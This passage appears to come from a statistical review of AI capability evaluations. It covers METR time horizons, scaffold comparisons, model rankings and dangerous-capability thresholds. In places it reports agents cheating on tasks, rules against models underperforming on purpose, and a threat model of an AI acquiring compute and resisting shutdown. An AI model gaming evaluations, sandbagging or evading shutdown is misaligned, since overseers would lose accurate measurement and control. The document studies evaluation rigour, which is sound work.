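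The median is not a better estimate than the published figure, though. Half of the specifications use a very uncertain noise correction, half leave out tasks on which the model's success looks genuine, and none accounts for failed human attempts. Del Giudice and Gangestad would analyse these kinds of alternatives separately.

METR could test more combinations of these choices without new runs. Combining twelve curves, two sets of tasks, three treatments of task length (as recorded, capped or corrected for noise), two weightings of task families and two treatments of failed human attempts would give 288 specifications. A few would fail because some flexible curves never cross 50% once the simulation adds noise. Using the same bootstrap samples for the rest would let METR separate disagreement between specifications from uncertainty about the tasks. METR could also calculate the growth trend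 under each combination to check whether several small changes together alter a conclusion that survives each one alone.

### Claude Code and Codex compared with METR's scaffolds

METR has also tested one run choice, the scaffold. It measures most horizons in two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. Critics have suggested that the AI companies' own coding scaffolds would give longer horizons, so in February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

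Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, close to the 50% expected from two equally good scaffolds. Codex did so in 14.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe, but the difference would be significant in a conventional two-sided test only if the share were below 2.5%.

METR concludes that the company scaffolds don't make a huge difference for these models. The percentages support that cautious conclusion, but they don't show that the scaffolds are equivalent. Intervals for a single model's horizon have usually spanned a factor of about 2 in each direction. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks is more precise, but it could still have missed an effect of 20 or 30%.

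METR looked for tasks on which the company scaffolds did much worse than its own, read those transcripts, and found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. Because METR searched only for tasks where the company scaffolds did worse, any bias from the search would favour them, but they still didn't come out ahead. On the other hand, METR compared each company scaffold with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a possible model-scaffold interaction.

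METR also considered whether the company scaffolds needed more tokens. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, in every scaffold. METR plotted each agent's score at smaller token counts, treating any run still unfinished at that count as a failure. The score for Opus in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

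This check covers one model in one scaffold. The plot also can't replace runs with smaller token budgets, because the scaffold displayed how many tokens the agents had left.

Other settings might still have helped. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, could do better there than GPT-5, although METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. In some transcripts, agents acted as if a user were present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more work. METR thinks that extra prompting against giving up early could improve results moderately.

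### The level and the trend

Kwa and colleagues were more interested in how fast horizons grow than in any one horizon. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on model release date and found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240).

This growth rate is more robust than the horizons because many errors affect all models alike. If every true horizon is half the reported one, the line on a logarithmic plot moves down but keeps its slope. Models then reach any given horizon one doubling time later, or about seven months. Even if the reported horizons were ten times too long, the delay would be only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years.

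| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (Kwa and colleagues) | 4–6 times shorter | 204 days instead of 207 |
| Human times all too long or too short by the typical difference between people (ErnestScribbler) | A factor of 2.3 either way | Under 10% |
| Including failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer | Under 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified instead of METR's tasks, recent models only (Kwa and colleagues) | Probably too short for weaker models | About 70 days instead of 143 |

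The last row shows how errors in task lengths can distort the trend. SWE-bench Verified's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. They understate the time METR's contractors need, more so for the easiest tasks than for harder ones. An error that varies with task length affects weak and strong models differently, so it changes the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar risk in METR's own data. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the doubling time could change. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

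The trend also depends on the years included. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 1.1 release, puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year (a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months), compared with about 3-fold before 2024 (roughly 7.6 months). *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refitted the results of 18 models and got a doubling time of about four months with several methods, so the faster recent growth doesn't seem to result from fitting a logistic curve.

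Growth from one model to the next is much less certain. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of roughly five hours. With all the tasks, the horizon rises to 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. With only the private tasks, the rise is smaller and implies a doubling time of nearly five months, if Opus 4.5 stays near five hours.

### The statistical re-analysis of October 2026

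*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's results for 26 models. It questions the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Its first statistical model replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. Its second also estimates each task's difficulty separately, allows for links between tasks in the same family, and accounts for repeated attempts usually ending the same way. An AI model's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the logistic model predicts about 60%.

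Both did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of the researchers' measures of predictive accuracy. The estimated difficulty hardly rises for task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes, and is close to a straight line elsewhere. A steady doubling time therefore does not imply steady progress in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

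The new estimates differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope logistic curve. That agreement fits better with the shared-slope estimate of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not support the 12-hour figure, which comes from a curve with its own slope.

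Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that the statistical model doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons, so it doesn't build in the trend. But even robust past growth doesn't determine future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves that matched the data about equally well and were similar for the past, but gave very different forecasts.

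The evidence therefore shows that horizons on this kind of software task have grown exponentially, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a model with a 7-hour horizon from one with a 12-hour horizon. Decisions that depend on whether a model has passed a danger threshold require knowing the length of its horizon, which is less certain than the growth trend.

### How METR now qualifies its estimates

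In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, released on November 20. They also say these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Exponential growth continues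 on tasks that a program can check, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

The longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but their human completion times are estimates, so task lengths may still be wrong. The open-ended tasks bring new analysis choices. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The choice of bar and graders could affect measured progress as much as the choice of curve does.

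## Testing the claim that one model is better than another

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares four models released in the same week of September 2026, using their launch scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Judged by these scores alone, Meta's model would seem the best at coding and Anthropic's well behind.

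Nobody had run the four models under the same conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) includes only two rival models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, both already released. According to Tenten, a site for developers, Meta ran its own model in mini-SWE-agent at the highest reasoning setting and took its rivals' scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Customers couldn't yet use that setting because Meta hadn't finished testing its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls its model state-of-the-art in software engineering, but the 67.4% it gives for Fable 5.1 matches the figure Anthropic had already published.

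Marie doesn't object to copying scores, which can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar set-up. But the new model may get the newest scaffold and a careful search for good settings, while its rivals are represented by older results. Conditions can also differ a lot between tables. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% in Anthropic's and 46.7% in Meta's. Opus leads in both tables, but a reader who took Opus's score from Anthropic's table and GPT's from Meta's would conclude that GPT was about 20 points ahead.

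Even under identical conditions, the top DeepSWE scores would be too close to rank. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half tasks. If two models get different results on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the lead is about √(0.2/113), or 4.2 points. Muse Spark's 8-point lead over Fable is almost twice that, which makes it borderline statistically significant. Averaging several attempts per task would reduce the error somewhat.

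Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranks the models differently, with Fable 5.1 in Claude Code first at 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. This benchmark uses private company code, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers, but it has only ten tasks. With eight attempts at each, the standard error of Fable's score is between 5 and 15 points, depending on how often attempts at the same task end the same way.

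### Four meanings of "better"

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks in four scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Scaffold 4 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 58 | 55 | 49 | 56 | 62 |
| Model B | 57 | 60 | 50 | 52 | 54.75 | 60 |
| A's lead | +5 | −2 | +5 | −3 | +1.25 | +2 |

"A is better than B" could then mean any of four things:

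- A is ahead under one common scaffold. This holds for scaffolds 1 and 3 but not for 2 and 4. It is the right comparison for a company that already has a scaffold and is choosing a model to run in it.
- A is ahead on average over scaffolds, here by 1.25 points. A researcher would use this for a general claim about the models, as long as the scaffolds resemble the ones people use.
- A is ahead when each model has its best scaffold, here by 62 to 60. This suits a buyer who is free to choose any scaffold, or a researcher asking how much each model can do.
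- A is ahead under every specification. This is the dominance claim, and these scores don't support it. It matters to someone who has to choose a model before knowing how people will run it, such as a cloud provider whose customers bring their own scaffolds.

The DeepSWE launch scores don't establish any of these. They come closest to the best-scaffold comparison, but Meta and its rivals didn't all search for the best scaffold in the same way.

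### How developers' own scaffolds bias the comparison

Testing two models in the same scaffold can favour one of them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Meta as saying that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code, its own coding scaffold, so that the two would work best as a pair. Comparing the model with a rival in Muse Code would therefore give Meta's model an advantage. Meta reports training Muse Spark 1.3 in a diverse set of scaffolds, which should help it in unfamiliar ones. Such training also makes a neutral scaffold harder to find, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained in a public one such as mini-SWE-agent.

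One solution is to run both models in both developers' scaffolds. Suppose A scores 70 in its own developer's scaffold and 62 in B's, while B scores 68 in its own and 60 in A's. A's margin over B is then +10 points in A's scaffold and −6 in B's. The average of these margins gives A a lead of 2 points, and half the difference between them gives a home advantage of 8 points, which is how much a model gains from running in its own developer's scaffold. Averaging removes the home advantage only if it is about the same size for both models. Adding a scaffold that neither developer built partly checks this.

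In a best-scaffold comparison, the main source of bias is unequal effort. Starace points out that when one team tests model A in its best scaffold and another team does the same for B, the result partly measures the quality of the two scaffolds. The number of scaffolds tried matters even if all of them are equally good. Suppose the models are equally good too, and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points. If A's developer reports the best of ten scaffolds and B's the best of two, A will appear about 3 points ahead on average.

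To prevent this, the evaluator can give both models the same budget for trying scaffolds, choose each model's scaffold on one set of tasks, and compare the models using those scaffolds on new tasks. If the evaluator averages over scaffolds instead, the main risk is the padding described earlier.

### Are the reversals real?

In the worked example, A leads in two scaffolds and B in the other two. Before concluding that the better model depends on the scaffold, the evaluator has to check how much noise could have changed each lead.

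Suppose the models get different results on 20 or 21 of the tasks in each scaffold. In scaffold 1, for example, A might solve 13 of these and B the other 8. The standard error of each lead is then about 4.5 points. All four leads are about one standard error or smaller, so we can't tell from any of them which model is really better.

Noise could also easily have produced the reversals. If A's true lead were 1.25 points in every scaffold, and the noise in the four leads were independent, each model would lead at least once in about 84% of experiments. Even if A's true lead were 5 points in every scaffold, B would lead in at least one scaffold 44% of the time.

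A better test compares the leads with one another. For each task and scaffold, the evaluator records 1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. If the scaffold makes no difference to the comparison, each task's four numbers could equally well have appeared in any order. The evaluator shuffles them within every task, recalculates the four leads and measures how much they vary. After a few thousand repeats, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the leads vary at least as much as the observed leads. Shuffling leaves A's average lead unchanged, so the test can detect only a model-scaffold interaction.

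The result depends on the task-level data. The four leads have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, about what independent noise of 4.5 points would produce. But the scaffolds were tested on the same tasks, so they probably share some of the noise, and shared noise doesn't make the leads differ. The largest contrast is 8 points, between +5 in scaffold 1 and −3 in scaffold 4. If the noise is independent, this difference has a standard error of 6.4 points (p = 0.21). If the task results correlate at 0.5 between the two scaffolds, the standard error falls to 4.5 points (p = 0.08). Both p-values are too low, because this is the largest of six possible contrasts.

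Starace instead used a regression that models the log-odds of success with effects for the scaffold, the model and the difficulty level, plus a separate baseline for each question. Starace then used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the fit improves significantly when the scaffold's effect can differ between models. It improved significantly no matter how the crashed attempts were handled. But repeated attempts by the same agent at the same question tend to have the same outcome, and a baseline shared by all agents doesn't account for this. The test may therefore be too likely to detect an interaction between model and scaffold. The scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain part of the effect.

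An interaction doesn't necessarily change which model is ahead. Suppose A beats B by 50% to 40% in a weak scaffold, and a stronger scaffold raises both models' log-odds of success by the same amount, taking A to 90%. B then reaches about 86%, so A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. This is an interaction on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, and A leads in both scaffolds. To show a real reversal, the evaluator needs reliable evidence that A is ahead in one scaffold and B is ahead in another.

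If the models disagree on 20% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 630 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 percentage points, and about 1,740 for a lead of 3. With 100 tasks, the test would usually miss reversals of the size seen in the example.

### Testing for dominance

The experiment may have been too small to detect an interaction, so failing to find one doesn't show that A dominates B. In scaffold 4, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −12 to +6 points, so B could be well ahead there.

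To support a dominance claim, the evaluator has to start from the assumption that B is at least as good as A and test whether the data reject it under each specification. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, A passes if its lead is more than 1.645 standard errors, which is 7.4 points in the example. Because A has to pass every test, extra tests only make a false claim of dominance less likely, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of tests.

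This standard is hard to meet. If A were truly 10 points ahead in all four scaffolds and the noise were independent, A would pass all four tests only about a quarter of the time. A weaker claim is often more useful, such as that A is never more than 5 points worse than B. To support that claim, A needs a lower limit above −5 in every scaffold. The limits in the example are −2.4, −9.4, −2.4 and −10.4, so A passes in scaffolds 1 and 3 but fails in 2 and 4.

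Removing a difficult specification makes dominance easier to show, so the evaluator should settle the list of specifications before the runs. The claim also covers only the specifications on that list, so B could still do better with another scaffold.

### How often models keep their order

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) appears to offer strong evidence that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and concludes that rank order is stable even when scores are not. In one test, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used a particular scaffold, used the remaining agents to choose a small set of tasks, and checked whether those tasks could reproduce the held-out agents' results on the full benchmark.

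With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the small set ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly (a Kendall correlation of 0.80). Predictions of the scores themselves were worse, explaining 65% of the variance. On Online Mind2Web, these predictions were less accurate than guessing the average, although the rankings still correlated above 0.90.

However, each agent in this study is a model together with its scaffold. Both rankings come from the same runs, one using all the tasks and the other only some. The study therefore shows that a subset of tasks can replace the full benchmark for ranking agents, even agents with a new scaffold. It doesn't test whether model A still beats model B when both use a different scaffold.

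Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the small set of tasks is part of the full set. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, randomly chosen tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.980, the same as Ndzomga's recommended method. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds. If one pair of agents in ten is in the wrong order, the errors are probably mostly between closely matched agents, which are the hardest to rank.

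Ndzomga's method can still reduce the number of tasks a comparison needs. It keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents' attempts solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails provide little evidence about which of two models is better. If switching to 100 tasks of medium difficulty doubled both A's lead and the share of tasks on which the models disagree, the lead would be about 1.4 times as large relative to its standard error. However, the score would no longer describe performance on the whole benchmark, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

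*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* does move the same models between scaffolds. Its test on τ-bench used 15 retail tasks and one attempt per task. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The paper concludes that the scaffold changes how the models rank, because GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in one scaffold and finishes last in another. But Sonnet is never behind, and the only reversal is between Haiku and GPT-4o, each of which leads by a single task when it is ahead. When the researchers reran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold with nothing changed, it went from 11 tasks to 13 (0.733 to 0.867). A rerun can therefore change a score by more than the one-task leads in the reversal. The same noise also undermines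 the claim that Sonnet dominates the other two models.

Sonnet's largest lead over Haiku, three tasks, also calls for caution because it comes from the few-shot scaffold, whose worked examples for the airline tasks came from the test itself. The retail tasks may not have this fault. Another reason for caution is that Haiku played the customer in every conversation, so one of the models being compared was part of the test environment.

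Some reversals are larger. The one between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *UniACE* was far too large for rerun variation to explain, though other conditions may have changed along with the scaffold. The inter-scaffold estimates in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* showed that how well the ranking holds also depends on the benchmark.

The same paper finds that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many it solves. It estimates an 84% probability that this task-specific variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. A model's lead could therefore be stable across scaffolds but come from different tasks in each. An evaluator who cares about a particular kind of task should check the lead on those tasks separately.

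The evidence suggests that a model with a large lead on one working scaffold will usually still lead on another, though there are exceptions. It gives little support for assuming the same when the lead is only a few points.

### Several metrics and partial orders

Models can also be hard to rank under a single specification, because they have different strengths. Suppose a scorer grades three models' attempts at 100 tasks as failed, partly complete or complete:

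| Model | Failed | Partly complete | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 35 | 20 | 45 |

A makes at least partial progress on 70 tasks and completes 50 of them, while C makes at least partial progress on 65 and completes 45. A therefore stochastically dominates C, meaning that it reaches every level of success at least as often. As a result, A's average score is at least as high as C's for any scoring that values a partly complete task no less than a failure and no more than a complete one.

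A completes more tasks, but B makes at least some progress on more of them, so the evaluator can't rank the two without knowing how much partial work is worth. A is better if partial work is worth less than half as much as a complete task, and B is better if it is worth more. Someone who needs finished work would choose A, while someone with a human colleague to finish the job might prefer B.

The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models but not others. A dominates C, while B is incomparable with both. The best available answer is the set of models that no other model dominates, here A and B. The same method applies to scaffolds if a model's score in each one counts as a separate metric. In the earlier example with four scaffolds, A and B are also incomparable on their measured scores.

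Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, show how to test whether one model is better than another on several metrics at once. For some metrics, such as cost, the size of a difference is meaningful, so the gap between $2 and $4 equals the gap between $4 and $6. Others, such as a reviewer's rating, may give only an order. Under their method, generalized stochastic dominance, one system dominates another if its expected value is at least as high for every way of valuing outcomes that respects these orders and differences.

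A system may look undominated in a sample by luck, so Garces Arias and colleagues add a significance test. They compare the system with each rival and conclude that it belongs in the undominated set only if every comparison is significant. They can also check how the p-values change if a given share of the sample is unrepresentative. Their example compares human writing with five ways of generating text from a language model, using one automatic metric and two human ratings. They conclude that human writing is still competitive. An agent evaluator could apply the method to success, cost and the number of unsafe actions.

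Each added metric makes dominance rarer, because a model has more chances to fall behind. If the evaluator includes a trivial metric, such as the length of the final message, almost every pair of models may become incomparable. The metrics therefore need the same justification as the specifications.

### Confidence sets for ranks

An evaluator comparing more than two models can report the range of ranks that the data allow for each one. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) starts with a confidence interval for the difference between every pair of models, widened to account for the number of comparisons. The order of a pair is resolved if its interval lies entirely above or below zero, and unresolved otherwise.

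Suppose the data reliably order only three pairs among four models: A is better than C and D, and B is better than D. A is better than two models, so its rank is 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, B's rank is between 1 and 3, C's is between 2 and 4, and D's is 3 or 4. An ordinary leaderboard would list the models from first to fourth, hiding that the data don't separate A from B, B from C, or C from D.

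These intervals are valid only if the evaluator chooses the number of tasks in advance and looks at the result once. But people often watch a leaderboard as results arrive and stop when one model seems clearly ahead. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times along the way. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30–51% of simulations.

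Their alternative remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. Imaginary gamblers start with one unit of money each and, on every task, bet a fixed fraction of their money that A will score higher than B. If A isn't better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. For each pair of models, the method averages the money of five gamblers who bet different fractions, from 3% to 50%.

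In scaffold 1 of the worked example, where A wins 13 tasks and B wins 8, the five gamblers would finish with an average of 1.3 units. A's 5-point lead is therefore far too little evidence that A is better. Some conclusions require more than 20 units under the full method, because it also guards against false claims about the other pairs.

An evaluator can use this to save money by dropping a model as soon as the data are enough to place it, for instance outside the top three. Khosravi and Huo found that this flexibility reduces statistical power only slightly when the evaluator checks the results once, halfway through or later. But the evaluator must fix the list of models in advance and run the tasks in random order.

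Rank sets describe uncertainty under one specification, so they don't show whether another scaffold would change the order. An evaluator can calculate them separately for each scaffold, or score each task by the share of scaffolds in which the model solved it. The second option ranks models by their average across scaffolds, so it can't support a dominance claim.

### Describing a result without a full ranking

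The wording should follow what the data resolved:

| Finding | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A is reliably ahead under every specification | "A was better than B in all four scaffolds tested." |
| A is reliably ahead in some, and the rest are unresolved | "A was better in scaffolds 1 and 3. The results for 2 and 4 do not show which model is better." |
| Each model is reliably ahead somewhere | "A was better in scaffold 1, and B was better in scaffold 4." |
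| The models have different strengths | "A completed more tasks, while B made at least partial progress on more." |
| Nothing is resolved | "The test did not show which model is better." |

The last of these does not mean that the models are equal, since showing that would require an equivalence test with a stated margin. It also helps to report the range of differences that remain possible. In the worked example, even if the noise is independent across scaffolds, the 95% interval for A's average lead runs from about −3 to +6 points. A fair summary would be: "A averaged 1.25 points more than B over four scaffolds, with each model ahead in two. The data do not show which model is better on average, or whether the answer depends on the scaffold."

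The wording for the DeepSWE scores also has to include who ran each test: "Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% in Meta's own test with mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is less than two of the 113 tasks, and the scores do not come from a controlled comparison."

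## Testing claims about dangerous-capability thresholds

AI companies set dangerous-capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. Each threshold describes a capability that would make serious harm much easier, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. To treat a model as safely below a threshold, a company has to support the claim that the model lacks the capability under any realistic elicitation, which is called a rule-out claim.

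### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

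In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still preparing. The classification requires additional safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch. The company then strengthened the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of OpenAI requests designed to get around them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took these steps without proof that the model was above the threshold, because it couldn't show that the model was below it.

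Anthropic updated two of its thresholds in 2026, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

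Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define their own risk tiers in advance.

The 2025 versions of these documents had similar requirements for elicitation. Under its framework, OpenAI aimed to measure what the expected attacker could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's framework called for suitable scaffolding and other aids. The EU code called for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what the relevant attackers could do, and for steps to stop models from underperforming on purpose. Before version 3, Anthropic's policy had evaluators test models without safety training and allow for scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

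### Why a median can hide the danger

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. One range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

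The median attempt failed, but three succeeded, which shows that the model can take over this network. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%.

A median across specifications is misleading. If an agent completes an attack in three of twelve specifications, its median result is a failure, but an attacker will look for one of the three that work.

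Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. If an agent fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. Even 300 failures are little evidence of how the agent would perform with a better scaffold.

Which specifications are realistic also depends on the attacker. A criminal group may have a few thousand dollars and a public scaffold, while a government can pay a team of engineers to work on elicitation for months. Anyone making a rule-out claim should state which attackers it covers.

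### How the best result can mislead

Even the highest score among the specifications tested may be well below what later users will achieve. Starace cites an early example from a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If the threshold had been 50%, only the second test would have shown the model crossing it. SWE-bench doesn't measure danger, but an evaluator who tested a dangerous capability with similarly weak elicitation could underestimate it by just as much. METR's original paper on time horizons treats its results as lower bounds for this reason.

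The best score can also be too high, because the evaluator picked it for being the highest. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 40% in all 12 specifications, and each is tested on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. The highest of 12 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean, so the best specification should score about

40 + 1.63 × 6.9 ≈ 51%

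although none of them is really better than the others. At least one will reach 50% in about 71% of such experiments. Running every specification on the same tasks makes the scores rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between specifications, the expected best score falls to about 48%.

An evaluator can't assume that the inflation from selecting the best score cancels out the underestimate from leaving some scaffolds untried. The evaluator can estimate the inflation, but not how much an untried scaffold would add to the score.

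### A fresh test and a stated margin

The evaluator can remove the selection bias by running the winning specification again on new tasks and using only the new score. If no new tasks will be available, the evaluator should set some aside before the search begins. Rerunning the specification on the old tasks would remove the bias from random variation between runs, but not the bias from choosing a specification that happens to suit those tasks.

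Retesting only the highest-scoring specification can make an evaluator miss a real danger. In the example above, suppose one specification has a true pass rate of 50% and the other eleven have 40%. The better one scores highest only about 45% of the time. In the remaining experiments, the evaluator would retest one of the others, get a score near 40%, and miss the danger. Retesting the top three would include the better specification about 74% of the time. The extra runs are worthwhile when missing a danger would be very harmful.

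The evaluator then needs a rule for deciding whether the fresh score is low enough. Three rules are possible for an invented threshold of 60% and a fresh test of 100 tasks. The simplest clears the model if it scores below 60%. A stricter rule requires the one-sided 95% upper limit, about 1.645 standard errors above the score, to be below 60%. The strictest also adds a margin of 5 points to that limit, to allow for better elicitation by other people. The table shows how often each rule would make a mistake:

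| Rule for clearing the model | Clears a model whose true rate is 62% | Clears a model at 57% that others could raise to 62% | Fails to clear a model at 50% that nobody could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 60% | 30% | 69% | 3% |
| Upper limit below 60% | 2% | 13% | 38% |
| Upper limit plus 5 points below 60% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 76% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model (a false negative) than to take an unnecessary precaution. Suppose the model is equally likely to be the one in the third column or the one in the fourth. The strictest rule has the lowest expected loss if a false negative is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, and the middle rule does if it is only twice as bad. Testing on more tasks makes unnecessary precautions rarer. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the middle rule would hold back the harmless model about 1% of the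 time instead of 38%.

The margin should reflect how much elicitation has improved earlier models, and the evaluator should set it before the fresh test. Five points is probably too little for a quick test. The gain in Pimpale and colleagues' example was 1.2 in log-odds, which would raise a model from 43% to about 72%. Signatories to the EU code are also asked for a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability.

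A fresh test delays the answer, which matters if people are already using the model. A developer can take precautions as soon as the best score raises concern and relax them only if the fresh test supports doing so. Selection bias may then lead to some unnecessary precautions, but a dangerous model won't be in use without precautions while the developer runs the fresh test.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

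In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models developed from it over the next six months, could cause either of two dangers. The first was making AI researchers more than ten times faster, and the second was acquiring computing resources and continuing to run while people tried to shut it down. METR used the 50% time horizon as its main measure and judged that a model with a horizon under 20 hours would not be capable of either.

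It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and then checked several alternatives:

| Specification | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 2 h 42 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 h |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating runs counted as successes | About 3 h 50 min |
| Without the faulty tasks, and with cheating runs counted as successes | About 5 h 15 min |

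A rule-out claim depends on the highest of these results, 5 hours 15 minutes. This is well below 20 hours, but its 95% interval extends to 17.4 hours. METR describes even this result as far from concerning. The estimate is deliberately generous because it gives the model credit for cheating and leaves out tasks that METR identified by looking only at failures.

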